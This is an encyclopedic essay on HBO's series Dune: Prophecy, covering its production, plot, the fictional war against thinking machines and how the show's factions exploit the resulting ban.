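# Dune: Prophecy (2024) and life under the ban on thinking machines

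## The series and the war behind the ban

*Dune: Prophecy* is an American science fiction television series that HBO first showed in six weekly episodes, from 17 November to 22 December 2024. It is set in the universe of Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) and is a prequel to Denis Villeneuve's film adaptations, which came out in 2021 and 2024, with a third due in December 2026. The novel and the films follow Paul Atreides (played by Timothée Chalamet in the films), a young nobleman who becomes a messiah on the desert planet Arrakis. The series takes place about ten thousand years before his birth. Emily Watson, who plays the central character, also puts the gap at 10,000 years in Michigan Public's *'Dune: Prophecy' series tackles how women view and wield power* (2024).

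The people of the series travel between stars but have no computers. Their ancestors fought a long war against thinking machines, the story's term for computers, robots and artificial intelligence that do the work of a human mind. After winning, they banned making, owning or using such machines. By Paul's time the ban is so old that hardly anyone mentions it. In *Dune: Prophecy* the ban is still recent. Guests at an engagement ceremony scream at the sight of a mechanical toy, and some of the most powerful people in the story have begun to break the ban.

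### Production and the second season

Legendary Television, sister company to the studio behind the films, ordered the series in 2019 under the title *Dune: The Sisterhood*. Villeneuve planned to direct the first episode but had no time once work on his second *Dune* film advanced. The showrunner, who is in charge of writing and production, changed several times. Diane Ademu-John, who developed the series with Alison Schapker, left the post soon after shooting began in November 2022, and Schapker has held it alone since. The first director also left, and production stopped for some months. Anna Foerster took over and directed three of the six episodes. Filming in Budapest and Jordan ended in December 2023.

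Lazzari (2025), in *Dune: Prophecy, Season 1*, calls the series an adaptation of *Sisterhood of Dune* (2012), a novel by Brian Herbert, Frank Herbert's son, and Kevin J. Anderson. HBO's weaker wording, "inspired by", fits better. Schapker explained in November 2024 that the characters' pasts come from the Great Schools of Dune, the trilogy that *Sisterhood of Dune* begins, while the present-day plot is new. Readers of the novels therefore know much about the heroine's youth and her family's grudges, but the books don't help them guess who is behind the villain.

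HBO ordered a second season before the first had finished. Warner Bros. Discovery's *HBO Renews DUNE: PROPHECY For A Second Season* reports that the opening episode drew about 15 million viewers across the countries where the company's streaming service then operated. Shooting began in November 2025. According to HBO Max's *HBO Original drama series 'Dune: Prophecy' begins production on season two* (2025), the new season has eight episodes, with locations in Hungary, Jordan and Spain, and adds Indira Varma, Ashley Walters and Tom Hollander to the cast. Filming ended in March 2026, according to Krajewski's *Kultowe uniwersum science fiction nie skończy się wraz z Diuną 3* (2026).

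Older pages still list the new season for 2026, with some reason. HBO included a little of its footage in a December 2025 video about the coming year, and as late as 30 June Hunt (2026), in *HBO's Forgotten Sci-Fi Masterpiece Spinoff Re-Enters Streaming Charts*, repeated the date, though he found the lack of publicity odd. The date then slipped. In August webindia123's *'Dune: Prophecy' season 2 will have "lot of new elements'* (2026) reported that the season had no release date, and Krajewski expected *Dune* to return to the screen the following year. Franklin (2026), in *HBO Chief Offers 2027 TV Seasons Updates*, lists seven titles that Casey Bloys, the head of HBO, said in September would appear before 31 May 2027, and *Dune: Prophecy* is not among them. This is weak evidence for a premiere in the second half of 2027 rather than the first, because Bloys may only have answered the questions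 he was asked. No report is firmer than that of the Indian magazine *The Week*, which called a 2027 premiere likely at the end of November 2026.

### The first season in brief

Four parties drive the plot. The Corrino court rules the Imperium, the interstellar empire that the victors founded after the war. The court consists of Emperor Javicco, Empress Natalya, their daughter and heir Ynez, and Javicco's illegitimate son Constantine. The Sisterhood is an order of trained women led by Valya Harkonnen and her sister Tula. It supplies the Great Houses, the noble families of the Imperium, with Truthsayers, who attend rulers and detect lies. It also runs a secret breeding program, arranging marriages and births to shape future rulers. House Richese is a Great House whose duke, Ferdinand, thinks society may one day have a use for thinking machines again. Desmond Hart is a soldier back from Arrakis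 who belongs to no house and can burn people to death from the inside without touching them.

Thirty years before the main events, Raquella, the founder of the Sisterhood, foresees a reckoning by fire as she dies. Valya then uses the Voice, a commanding tone that the hearer's body obeys, to make Raquella's successor Dorotea kill herself before she can destroy the breeding program. In the present, Valya has arranged for Ynez to marry Pruwet Richese, who is nine years old. Desmond burns the boy to death, and the Emperor's Truthsayer burns at the same moment on another planet. Javicco, who had misgivings about the match, arrests Desmond but then uses him at Natalya's suggestion. Desmond burns a group of captured rebels before the Landsraad, the assembly of the Great Houses, and sets out to destroy the Sisterhood. Meanwhile, Tula keeps a dying student, Lila, alive with a forbidden machine. She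 discovers that a virus that feeds on fear killed Desmond's victims, and that Desmond is the son she gave up at birth. In the last episode, Javicco learns how much the Sisterhood has steered his life and stabs himself. Lila, with the dead Dorotea speaking through her, wrecks Anirul, the artificial intelligence that stores the Sisterhood's genetic records. Valya survives the virus by letting go of her fear, and sees in a vision that an unknown person had a machine implant the weapon in Desmond. She escapes to Arrakis with Ynez and Ynez's lover, the swordmaster Keiran Atreides. Tula embraces her son, and his guards arrest her.

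Some summaries of the series say the war ended eighty years ago, while Jeff Spry's *What was the War of the Thinking Machines in 'Dune: Prophecy'?* puts it at roughly 116. The difference probably comes from the thirty-year jump in the first episode. If the engagement ceremony of Ynez and Pruwet takes place 116 years after the war, Raquella's deathbed in the opening scenes falls 86 years after it. The larger figure applies to the main story. Either way, the war is recent enough for families to still hate each other over what their great-grandfathers did in it.

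### Two accounts of the war

Herbert named this war the Butlerian Jihad, and the makers of the series also call it the Machine Wars. Different books give two versions of what happened in it, with quite different reasons for the ban.

Frank Herbert wrote very little about the war, which is ancient history by the time of *Dune*. The novel's main statement about it comes from an old woman of the Bene Gesserit, as the Sisterhood is called by then. She tells Paul that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this only "permitted other men with machines to enslave them". In her account, most people stop thinking for themselves, and whoever owns the machines then has power over them. This could happen even if the machines had no desires of their own. Spry sums it up as a story of over-reliance, in which the machines tempted people to dominate those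 who lacked them. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Herbert's near-immortal emperor explains that the rebels were attacking a machine-like attitude in people as much as the machines themselves. The glossary of *Dune* does list "conscious robots" among the things the Jihad destroyed, but Herbert never put them in charge.

In the novels that Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson began with *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), humanity's enslaver is Omnius, a single machine mind spread across many worlds. TheWrap's *'Dune: Prophecy' Opening Explained* retells the story. It starts as Frank Herbert's account does, with people who build machines so that they don't have to think, but then departs from it. The machines grow cleverer, Omnius concludes that humanity is inefficient and stops taking orders, and the machines enslave the human race. Generations later, Serena Butler leads a revolt that turns into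 a century of war and kills billions. The war ends at the Battle of Corrin, from which House Corrino takes its name.

Spry names the war after Manion Butler, while TheWrap names it after Serena. In the novels, Manion is the name of both Serena's father, a leading politician, and her small son, whose murder by a robot sets off the revolt. The prequels also keep part of Frank Herbert's older story, in which men with machines enslave other men. A band of ambitious humans called the Titans use thinking machines to seize a lazy empire. One of them then leaves too much of the work to the software, which takes over as Omnius and enslaves both the Titans and their subjects.

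The two accounts imply different reasons for the ban. In Frank Herbert's account, thinking machines are dangerous because they give their owners power over people who don't have them, and because their users stop doing things for themselves. A law against them is then largely a law about power among humans. If Omnius is the enemy, the machine itself is dangerous, and someone who believes this has good reason to fear even a toy, because a small machine in innocent hands could be the start of another Omnius.

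*Dune: Prophecy* opens on the Omnius side of this divide. Valya recounts the human uprising and its victory in voiceover while a giant war robot crosses a battlefield, firing blue beams at running soldiers. The war is between people and machines, with no human masters behind the robot. Spry rightly traces the scene to the 2002 novel and notes that Frank Herbert's books contain no such spectacle. Some critics have held the choice against the series. Valya also has a personal reason for recounting the war. According to the official history, a Harkonnen deserted the battlefield, and her family has lived in disgrace ever since, while the Atreides came out of the war as heroes. She refuses to accept that verdict, and her refusal motivates much of what she does in the following six episodes.

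Even so, the series takes less from the prequels than the robot's presence suggests. TheWrap points out that the episode covers only the end of the war and doesn't explain how the machines came to power or what exactly counts as a thinking machine. The first season also doesn't confirm that Omnius ever existed in this version of the story, let alone that he survives. The final vision, in which a person has a machine plant a weapon inside a soldier, could fit either account. If the person is giving the orders, a human is using a machine to gain power over other humans, which is what the old woman warns Paul about in Frank Herbert's novel.

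### The commandment and the schools

Both accounts end with the same sentence: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." It appears in the Orange Catholic Bible, a scripture that religious leaders in Herbert's universe compiled from older faiths after the war. TheWrap calls it the highest doctrine in the book. The ban is both a religious commandment and a law, and Spry notes that owning a thinking machine is a capital crime. People who hold strictly to the ban are called Butlerians, as were the rebels who fought the war.

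The commandment forbids only machines in the likeness of a human mind, so spaceships, weapons and industrial equipment remain legal as long as nothing in them thinks. Herbert's characters were already arguing in 1965 over how close the likeness must be to break it. When Paul recites the line in *Dune*, the old woman tells him that the text should have forbidden machines that "counterfeit" a human mind. Her version seems narrower, since a device may resemble a mind in some respect without passing for one.

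After the ban, people in Herbert's universe had to be trained to do the navigation, medicine and calculation that their civilisation had left to computers. Paul's visitor describes this as a gain, because the revolt took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop. TheWrap lists five Great Schools that grew up to provide this training, and they explain a good deal about who has power in the series.

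The Spacing Guild holds a monopoly on faster-than-light travel. Without computers, nobody can calculate a safe course at such speeds, so the Guild comes to rely on navigators who take large amounts of spice, a drug that gives them a limited view of the future. Spice comes only from Arrakis, which is why the desert planet matters so much to an emperor. Mentats are human calculators who train in memory and strict logic and drink sapho juice to sharpen their minds. Rulers consult them as they once consulted machines. Suk doctors have taken over medicine, and the physician in the series who examines the burned bodies, and dies because of what she finds, has Suk training. The Swordmasters of Ginaz are elite fighters, and Keiran Atreides serves the Corrino court as a Swordmaster.

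The fifth school is the Sisterhood. Its public role is to provide Truthsayers, who watch a speaker's voice and body for signs of a lie. This school brings its members closer to the centre of government than any other, because a ruler who relies on a Truthsayer lets her make some of his judgments for him. Javicco has kept the ban all his life, but he learns too late that other people have been doing much of his thinking.

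The people who replaced thinking machines did not manage entirely without them. In the Great Schools novels, the founder of the Mentat school learned his methods from a robot and hides its surviving memory core from the Butlerian mobs. The Sisterhood in those novels also conceals computers that hold its breeding records, evidently because even the best-trained women in the Imperium could not trace the bloodlines of every Great House over generations in their heads. The television series has turned these computers into Anirul.

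## What the ban forbids and which machines survive it

Anirul breaks the ban on any reading, but other devices in the series are harder to classify without a definition of a thinking machine. The commandment's wording suggests a machine that reasons as a person does (likeness). A stricter reading would cover any machine that acts without someone steering it (autonomy). Reverend Mother Mohiam's warning to Paul in *Dune* suggests a third definition, a machine to which people hand over judgments they should make themselves (replacement). The series adopts none of these definitions, but it shows enough devices to test them.

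Viewers, unlike the characters, can also use blue light to tell which devices the makers meant as thinking machines, though not why those devices count. Michael Enriquez, the visual effects supervisor, explains in VFX Voice's *Unveiling the Bene Gesserit for Dune* (2025) that the machines varied so much in design that his team needed one sign to connect them. They chose blue light, which nothing else in this world gives off. The war robot fires a blue beam, the toy lizard has blue eyes, and a blue glow fills Anirul's cavern.

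### The toy and the bomb

At the engagement ceremony, nine-year-old Pruwet Richese takes a small ball from his pocket. Its metal panels unfold into a lizard, which darts around the room while the guests scream, until Desmond Hart skewers it on his dagger. Emperor Javicco is appalled. Breaking the ban carries the death penalty, but he lets the matter drop after Pruwet's father, Duke Ferdinand, calls the lizard a toy and asks him not to take it so seriously. Desmond kills the boy later in the episode, without a trial. Enriquez says that the lizard looks like a plaything because the Richese family is more permissive about such technology, and that people in some parts of the galaxy don't care much about the ban because the machines make their lives easier.

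The lizard doesn't meet the likeness test, because it doesn't speak or calculate and the mind it resembles is an animal's. Jeremy Mesana, who supervised its animation, says in Image Engine's *Dune: Prophecy Case Study* that it had to seem "alive and aware", with the unpredictability of a real creature and the jerky motion of a clockwork one. It doesn't meet the replacement test either, since nobody has asked it to decide anything. But it runs about without anyone controlling it, and it keeps twitching with a blade through its body. Empress Natalya points to the same quality when she blames the toy for Pruwet's death. According to GamesRadar+, she tells his grieving father that thinking machines are "unpredictable".

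The rebels' bomb is a similar case. Keiran Atreides and his conspirators buy a flying thermal bomb from Ix, a planet known for its machines, and plan to kill the Emperor with it at the Landsraad. Desmond exposes the plot and, as Reactor recounts, tells the assembled nobles that the boy's toy lizard was the same kind of machine as the bomb. He has an obvious motive, because the comparison makes a murdered child sound like a dangerous criminal. Harrow Harkonnen, Valya's nephew, also calls the bomb a thinking machine in the next episode, according to Dune Wiki's *In Blood, Truth*, but he is trying to win Desmond's favour. Still, the comparison only works if the audience can see some resemblance between the toy lizard and the bomb, which have little in common except that they move by themselves.

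### Machines that nobody minds

Plenty of advanced technology causes no alarm. Most of it relies on the Holtzman effect, the fictional physics behind the personal shields in *Dune*. Jordan Goldberg, an executive producer, says in Winter Is Coming's *We talk to the cast and crew of Dune* that the writers enjoyed extending it to hovercraft, wheelchairs, and belts that hold prisoners in mid-air. The characters also have starships that fold space. None of these machines passes any of the three tests, although the shields show that the autonomy test needs a small refinement. In Herbert's universe, a shield stops a fast blade and lets a slow one through, with no one operating it at that moment. An automatic reaction is evidently acceptable, so autonomy has to mean something more, such as a machine picking its own movements.

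The Emperor's holotable is the most awkward exception. Image Engine, which made the effect, describes it as a strategic tool for analysing scenarios, following events on other planets and exploring "possible futures based on historical and genetic data". If the table does that, it does the work of a human mind in the palace of the man who enforces the ban, yet nobody objects to it. The table does much less in the scene the studio describes. Javicco wakes from a bad dream, goes to his war room and watches a projection of Desmond surviving an attack on Arrakis before a sandworm swallows him. This requires only a recording and a very good projector. The reference to genetic data would suit Anirul better, and the studio, which worked on both, may have confused them.

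Even if the table is only a projector, it is evidence against the broadest reading of the ban. Popverse's *Dune: Prophecy seemingly makes a major change to the canon* says that the victors outlawed even something as simple as a calculator. That may be true in the novels, but a device that shows a desert in three dimensions must do a lot of calculation, and this one stands in the Emperor's war room.

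Medical equipment is a closer comparison. According to Space.com's recap of the fourth episode, Valya's uncle Evgeny uses a levitating chair and depends on an inhaler for oxygen, and he dies when Valya withholds it. No one considers the chair or the inhaler sinful. Lila is left brain-dead by the Agony, a ritual in which a Sister takes poison to unlock the memories of her female ancestors. Tula pretends to let her die, then connects her to a glass chamber beneath the Sisterhood's school on the planet Wallach IX and orders Anirul to repair her brain with spice. Both patients need equipment to stay alive, but Evgeny's only supplies air, while Lila's has to work out how to repair a brain, and Tula hides it from almost everyone in the school.

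| Device | Reaction in the series | Likeness | Autonomy | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruwet's lizard | Panic, then the Emperor lets it pass | No | Yes | No |
| Rebels' flying bomb | Desmond and Harrow call it a thinking machine | No | Yes | No |
| Holtzman chairs, belts and hovercraft | None | No | No | No |
| Emperor's holotable | None | Only if it forecasts | No | Only if it forecasts |
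| Lila's chamber | Tula keeps it secret | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Anirul | The Sisterhood's leaders keep it secret | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Autonomy fits best because it covers every device that people in the story fear or hide and none that they accept. Likeness is closest to the text of the commandment, but likeness and replacement would both allow the lizard and the bomb.

Replacement better explains why anyone would want such a ban, if Frank Herbert's version of the war is the true one. But the people of the Imperium still hand over their judgment. Lazzari argues that the Great Houses turned to Truthsayers to protect themselves against deception because, without machines, they had lost any hope of complete and objective knowledge. They are content to let someone else judge for them as long as that person is human, but they scream at a machine that moves.

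### Anirul

The Sisterhood's machine takes its name from the order's founder, Raquella Berto-Anirul. In the third episode, set decades before the main story, she chooses young Valya to carry on her work and takes her to a vault under the school. Space.com's recap describes a store of DNA from the noble families, with thinking machines to analyse it. According to Image Engine, the computer survived the war. When someone switches it on, family trees of light spread across the cavern.

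Dan Herlihy, an art director at Territory Studio, which drew the original designs for the machine, says that the brief called for both an intelligent system and a library of bloodlines. The designers first imagined the data flowing in curved lines, like something alive, but the production asked for straight lines and sharp angles to match the blue light of the other machines.

The Sisters train other people to do without machines, but they use Anirul as more than a library. It speaks, voiced by Tanya Moodie, and it treats Lila. When Valya obtains a sample of Desmond's blood, Anirul finds both Atreides and Harkonnen ancestry in it and identifies him, which is how Tula learns that her son is alive. In the finale, she describes a death to Anirul, which identifies the type of weapon responsible and suggests that killing Desmond could end the attacks.

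A flashback in the finale shows how early the habit began. Valya brings the pregnant Tula to see Anirul and tells her that the child, the first to join the two bloodlines, could "shape worlds". Frew's *Dune: Prophecy finale recap & ending explained* records Tula's objection that a "mind can't be controlled forever, artificial or not". She is worried about autonomy, but Anirul never escapes anyone's control in that story. The harm to her family begins when Anirul makes a forecast about her unborn son and Valya starts planning his life around it. Tula gives him away to save him from those plans, putting a stillborn baby in his place. Desmond grows up among scavengers, hating the Sisterhood for abandoning him. Replacement accounts for this harm much better than it does for the panic at the palace.

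Tula's use of a machine breaks only with Frank Herbert's own novels and the films, as ComingSoon's *The Bene Gesserit's Link With Thinking Machines in Dune Movies & Prophecy Explained* points out. Popverse treated it as a break with all the novels, overlooking the hidden computers in the Great Schools books. Valya has known about Anirul since her youth, and the secret Tula keeps from her is Lila. Popverse had expected Valya to be furious on finding out that her sister had used a thinking machine.

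Saving Lila leads to the machine's destruction. She wakes with her ancestors' memories, and those ancestors can take over her body. Raquella is the first to do so and is helpful. In the last episode Dorotea takes over, still determined to destroy the breeding records. She frees herself from her restraints, drains a pool to show the students the skeletons of her murdered followers, and then wrecks Anirul. Recappers disagree about how badly she damaged it. Jeff Spry wrote that Anirul was "smashed to bits", while Frew says only that Lila seemingly destroyed it. Frew's caution is sensible, since the servers are built into the rock of a large cavern and the season ends before anyone goes back to look.

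### The machine virus

Anirul's last important task is to help explain how Desmond kills. The Sisters work this out slowly. In the first episode, Kasha Jinjo, the Emperor's Truthsayer, meets Desmond at court, has disturbing visions and travels to Wallach IX to warn Valya. She burns to death there at the same moment as Pruwet, and an autopsy is inconclusive.

Then the students begin to have nightmares. In the fourth episode Tula gives them spice and asks them to draw their dreams. Their drawings start out different, but soon they are all drawing a sandworm and two blue eyes in the dark. Jen is the only student who has never had the dream. The Cinemaholic's *Dune Prophecy Episode 4 Recap* says that the Sisters believe the eyes are God's, watching and judging them. There is also an innocent explanation, since heavy use of spice turns a person's eyes blue, and Lila's are blue when she wakes.

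Raquella gives the first explanation in the fifth episode. Using Lila's body, she examines Kasha's brain tissue and recognises the damage from the war. The disease she remembers attacked the liver, but this one attacks the amygdala, the part of the brain most closely associated with fear. She calls it a genetically modified RNA retrovirus that spreads through the air. If so, Kasha could have caught it from Desmond at court and brought it to the school. That would account for the students' dreams, although nobody says this outright.

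In the finale Tula and Sister Nazir, a physician, conclude that the virus feeds on fear and that Desmond controls it. They hope to make a cure, but one of them must first trigger the infection in her own body, and Nazir volunteers. She fails to master her fear, and before she burns she sees the monster of Arrakis and a pair of eyes watching "him", presumably Desmond. She says the watcher is "not human". When Tula reports this to Anirul, it replies that she is describing "a thinking machine on a nanoscale". Nerdist's *Dune: Prophecy Season Finale Recap* explains the disease as a swarm of tiny, entirely inorganic machines.

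The two diagnoses are hard to reconcile, because a retrovirus, even an engineered one, is made of biological molecules and a machine ordinarily is not. Perhaps Raquella found the carrier and Anirul identified what it carried, but the series leaves this open. The second diagnosis explains why Nazir's training was no use to her. Senior Sisters can neutralise poisons inside their own bodies, but Dune News Net's *Review* (2024) of the episode points out that they can't deal in the usual way with a weapon that no human made. The second diagnosis also means that Desmond, who burns people in the name of the ban, is spreading thinking machines wherever he goes.

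Valya survives because she stops resisting, the opposite of what Nazir did. When Desmond turns his power on her, both of them collapse, and she relives the day her brother Griffin nearly drowned in a frozen lake. Her struggle almost kills her before Tula reaches her and tells her to stop resisting. At a press conference that Spry reports in *'Dune: Prophecy' showrunner and Harkonnen stars dissect a stellar first season*, Schapker said the virus works on the part of the brain that makes people's fears take shape. As the infection advanced, she said, Desmond's fears drowned out the students' own, and none of them could get past the two blue eyes. Valya's task was "to kind of transmute the fear as opposed to the virus". Schapker said she had to let go of several fears, including that she had caused Griffin's ruin, that she would amount to nothing, and that her family would never recover its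 position.

The biology is thin but consistent. If the machines respond to activity in the amygdala, they have nothing to respond to once a victim stops being afraid, but fighting her fear keeps the amygdala active. The idea comes from *Dune*, where the Bene Gesserit recite a Litany Against Fear that tells the speaker to let fear pass over and through her. Inverse interprets the scene as giving the litany a different origin from the one fans knew. The effects artists took the words almost literally by having Valya's body break up into the snowstorm at the end of the sequence.

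### The person behind the blue eyes

Once she lets go of her own fear, Valya sees one of Desmond's memories. He is lying on his back after the sandworm attack, and a large machine with several arms is operating on his eye. The two blue eyes are the machine's lights. The Escapist points out that the eyes never belonged to Desmond. The whole school has been dreaming about his operation. Desmond has told everyone that the worm took his eye and gave him a gift in return, and the season doesn't establish whether he knows otherwise.

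The vision shows that a machine implanted something in Desmond and that a person was present, but not who that person was. Inverse's *Spicy Endings* notes that Valya saw no face and speaks only of another "hidden hand". Schapker didn't identify the person either in the *Los Angeles Times* interview *'Dune: Prophecy' boss Alison Schapker on the Season 1 finale and Valya's secret* (2024). She said Valya and Tula may not be the only ones who understood Desmond's potential, so the questions for later are who else saw it, and how and why they made him a weapon.

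Many viewers suspect Omnius, the machine ruler of the prequel novels. Spry thought the unsolved mystery might point to him, and Inverse makes the same guess. The best evidence comes from the fifth episode. Den of Geek's *Dune: Prophecy Episode 5 Review* reports that the dialogue mentions Omnius by name and makes Desmond's weapon a variation of the "Omnius plague", a disease that the machines spread in the novels. Winter Is Coming's review of the episode also took the link with the war as a sign that an artificially intelligent enemy was on its way. If the name is there, Omnius probably existed in the series' history, but that doesn't mean he survived. Anirul outlasted the war because people hid it and found it useful, and someone could have kept an old plague for the same reason.

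The effects studio Image Engine points to a different suspect, the Spacing Guild, which has a strong interest in who rules Arrakis. The studio's artists lit the operating machine from behind in cold blue and put a warm glow in the distance, with part of a figure visible against it. The concept artist Daniel Cox says the glow is "meant to suggest the presence of a Guild member". This is better evidence than the Omnius theory has, because it comes from people who built the shot and knew what they had been asked to put in it. It isn't conclusive, because an effects studio works from a brief for one scene, and the writers of a second season can decide that the figure was somebody else. A guildsman in the room might also be working for another party, human or machine.

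## How factions use the fear of machines

As far as the season shows, nobody at court knows about the operation on Desmond while they are fighting over the ban. They fight for ordinary political reasons. Many people break the ban, so whoever enforces it can choose which offenders to kill and which to forgive.

### The Emperor's exception

Emperor Javicco forgives Pruwet for his toy lizard because he needs the ships of the boy's father, Duke Ferdinand, to keep hold of Arrakis. Valya has quietly arranged this dependence, and the marriage will secure the ships. Britt, in *Dune Finally Reveals Its Infamous AI Overlords*, also attributes the Emperor's leniency to the alliance. Ferdinand can therefore laugh off a capital crime in front of the whole court. Empress Natalya reminds him that he is alive only because the Corrinos defeated the machines, and she is speechless when her husband lets the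 matter drop for the evening.

Javicco also tells Desmond that he would be glad to be free of the match. Desmond then finds Pruwet and tells the boy that a war is going on in plain sight, because the Sisterhood has too much power over the Imperium. He apologises, thanks Pruwet for his sacrifice and burns him.

Desmond Hart gives different listeners different reasons for killing Pruwet Richese. He tells Javicco that he did it because the Emperor wanted it. To Valya he calls the killing "justice", which GamesRadar+ takes to mean punishment for breaking the ban. Two episodes later, he tells the Landsraad that it was a lawful execution over a forbidden machine. He doesn't use that excuse for Kasha, the Truthsayer who burned at the same moment, and tells Valya only that she was corrupt and unworthy to serve the Emperor. He seems to have settled on the ban as a justification afterwards, but he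 may well have loathed the machine lizard too, since he stabbed it before the killing.

Natalya first says the toy probably caused the death, but Constantine soon lets slip to Pruwet's sister, while in bed with her, that Desmond was involved. Ferdinand storms in and threatens to overthrow Emperor Javicco, and Desmond burns him badly before Javicco calls Desmond off. House Richese then gives up its seat on the High Council, the Landsraad's inner circle, and Javicco loses the alliance for which he had forgiven the toy.

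### Natalya's push

By the fourth episode, everyone at court has heard that someone murdered Pruwet. Javicco asks Desmond whether he started the rumour, which he did not. According to Gizmodo's *Dune: Prophecy Is Now the Desmond Hart Show*, Natalya visits Desmond with Imperial surveillance files on "machine dealers trading in illegal technology". He works out that she leaked the truth herself, and she tells him that the Emperor sometimes needs "that little push".

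Exposing her husband helps him because it forces him to act. While the death is officially an accident, Javicco can avoid acting and go on looking weak. Once the nobles know that his favourite soldier killed a child, he must either disown Desmond or defend him. The only respectable defence is that the boy broke the ban, and if Javicco relies on it, he has to start enforcing the ban against other people. The files give Desmond a list of targets. They also show that the palace had been watching the dealers and leaving them alone.

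Jodhi May, who plays Natalya, doesn't see her as a cynic. She told Winter Is Coming that the Empress is suspicious of machines because she comes from a world of magic and mysticism and relies on instinct, on "maybe something very analogue". May said she agreed with Natalya about the danger of giving up one's own authority to something artificial. To prepare for the role, she also read about medieval queens who had to be the power behind the throne. On screen, Natalya is horrified by the lizard even though her reaction endangers an alliance her husband needs, and she later uses the same fear to regain influence over him.

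She also has a grievance unrelated to machines. In the fifth episode, she complains to Desmond that the Sisterhood took away her power and her daughter. Emperor Javicco used to follow her advice but now listens to a Truthsayer. Desmond also wants the Sisterhood gone, and he urges Javicco to expel every Truthsayer from the Landsraad. Javicco refuses because expelling them would suggest he has "something to hide".

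### The executions at the Landsraad

Valya also plans to use the fear of machines. Her spy Mikaela belongs to the rebel cell that is about to bomb the Landsraad, a plot that Reactor's recap describes as one the Sisterhood "seeded and guided". Valya intends to let the plot proceed until the last moment and then save the Emperor from a thinking machine in front of every Great House. Meanwhile, she and Natalya are both spreading the murder rumour, which is true, for opposite purposes. Valya's Truthsayers encourage their lords to believe it, and she persuades her nephew Harrow to demand an inquest.

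Harrow is still stumbling through his demand when Princess Ynez enters and publicly accuses Desmond of the killing. Sarah-Sofie Boussnina, who plays her, says in Winter Is Coming's *Travis Fimmel and his Dune: Prophecy costars break down last night's climactic scene* that Ynez thinks she has caught him, because he has already admitted it to her family. But Desmond admits it again, calls it an execution, and has guards drag in three of the rebels. He takes their bomb from his pocket and stamps on it. Then he compares Emperor Javicco to a sandworm that drives off lesser predators, promises no mercy for anyone caught using machine technology, and asks for the order, which Javicco gives with a nod.

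Desmond burns the rebels and the head of a Great House who had shown off a pocket-sized machine earlier in the episode. The nobleman has no known part in the plot, so his death is the best evidence that Desmond means what he says. It also shows every noble in the room that rank is no protection. Keiran Atreides, who helped plan the bombing, walks out unharmed because Desmond doesn't know about him. Afterwards Javicco tells Desmond that he can't do that again. Javicco is worried about the wounds Desmond's power has opened in his own body, and doesn't mention killing people without a trial.

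Travis Fimmel, who plays Desmond, thought the speech was "a lot about calling out the lies in front of everybody". Desmond does tell the Landsraad the truth about who killed Pruwet. But he also turns the murder into an official act after the fact, and Emperor Javicco becomes responsible for it by nodding.

In the next episode Javicco gives Desmond command of an elite regiment. Desmond soon searches for more than machines. His soldiers search a bar for smuggled spice, and he wants Harrow to help him prove that Valya is behind the smuggling. In the finale Natalya arrests her own daughter for trying to free Keiran. Javicco plans to send his wife away on a "tour of goodwill", but finds that she and Desmond now run the palace and will let him appear to be in charge.

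Fimmel and the producers describe Desmond as driven much more by a personal wound than by a cause. Fimmel told Winter Is Coming that Desmond hates himself and is trying to take his power back from people he thinks have hurt him. CinemaBlend quotes him talking about making people love you "so you can hurt 'em". Alison Schapker and Jordan Goldberg have compared Desmond to Rasputin, the holy man who gained influence over Russia's last imperial family, and May was also reminded of that court. Desmond's motives don't make his accusations false. Before the premiere, Goldberg asked whether Desmond might be right that the Sisterhood controls things. After the finale, Schapker told the *Los Angeles Times* that what Desmond had said to Valya all season turned out to be "very true".

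### Valya's case and Dorotea's answer

The Sisterhood has more to gain and more to lose from the ban than any other faction. Its Truthsayers fill a gap that the machines left, but it also hides a thinking machine, Anirul, under its school. Olivia Williams, who plays Tula, told Winter Is Coming that the Sisters wear veils, keep apart from men and make them believe that a Sister can always tell when they are lying. Emily Watson, who plays Valya, said that they treat truth as "a commodity" and decide who stays in power.

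Valya never formally argues her defence, and Dorotea dies before she can answer it at length, so viewers have to piece together both sides from scattered lines and the two women's actions.

Valya believes humanity needs better rulers. Goldberg links this idea to the sudden loss of technology. People stagnate without it, he says, the new schools compete to lead them forward, and the feeling spreads that "humanity needs a guide track". Raquella meant her breeding program to produce leaders who were wiser and easier to control. Valya wants to go further and put a Sister on the throne. Dorotea preaches humility and indirect power. She once criticised Valya for asking whether a Sister might withhold the truth from a ruler, which suggests she thinks Truthsayers should help rulers judge but should not choose them.

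Javicco's reign supports Dorotea's argument. In the finale, Valya tells him that he is a weak man, that the Sisterhood engineered his whole time as Emperor, and that it really wanted Ynez to rule. If so, the Imperium has had decades of poor government so that it could be better governed later. Valya also backed the rebels for years so that Javicco would need her help against them.

Breeding rulers also takes more records than anyone can remember. The ancestral memories that the Agony unlocks are little help in arranging other families' marriages. Gizmodo's recap of the finale describes a flashback in which Valya asks Anirul for two parents who could produce a future empress, and its answer is Javicco and Natalya. Dorotea thinks the breeding program is sinful, and if it can't work without a forbidden machine, she has another reason to end it. The two women could agree on every fact about the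 records and still be enemies, because Valya is willing to compromise on the ban to keep the program, and Dorotea isn't.

The choice of Natalya also turned out badly for the Sisterhood. Her marriage gave Valya the heir she wanted, but it also made Natalya empress, and she freed Desmond from his cell and helped him drive the Sisters out.

Finally, Valya believes that her Sisters can use a machine without coming under its control. Raquella's dying instruction was to use every tool, and according to Dune News Net, Valya maintains that responsible people can do so. A scene in the finale supports her view. Tula consults the machine Anirul, which tells her that only Desmond's death will stop the virus. She rejects the advice, arguing that he wasn't born a weapon, and leaves to talk to him.

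But Tula, unlike Valya, has a reason to resist the machine, because it is recommending her son's death. Valya had accepted its earlier forecast about the same child. "Responsible hands" is also a hard standard to apply in secret. Valya killed Dorotea, who could have told her that she was relying on the machine too much. Nobody can tell her now, because almost nobody outside her circle knows that the machine exists.

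### The bodies in the pool

At first, Valya uses the Voice only to stop Dorotea from destroying the breeding records. When Dorotea still won't give way, Valya makes her cut her own throat while Tula, Kasha and Francesca watch. The four must hide the killing in a school full of people trained to detect lies. According to Dune Wiki's *The High-Handed Enemy*, they do this with statements that are technically true. They can say, for example, that Dorotea died by her own hand.

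Valya then shows Anirul to her three friends. Tula says Dorotea's followers will never accept Anirul, so the four women use the Voice on the followers as well, forcing them to swear loyalty to Valya or take their own lives. Only Sister Avila survives. Valya has the bodies sunk in the courtyard pool and removes the dead women's names from the files. Thirty years later, the students believe that Dorotea killed herself and that her faction broke up.

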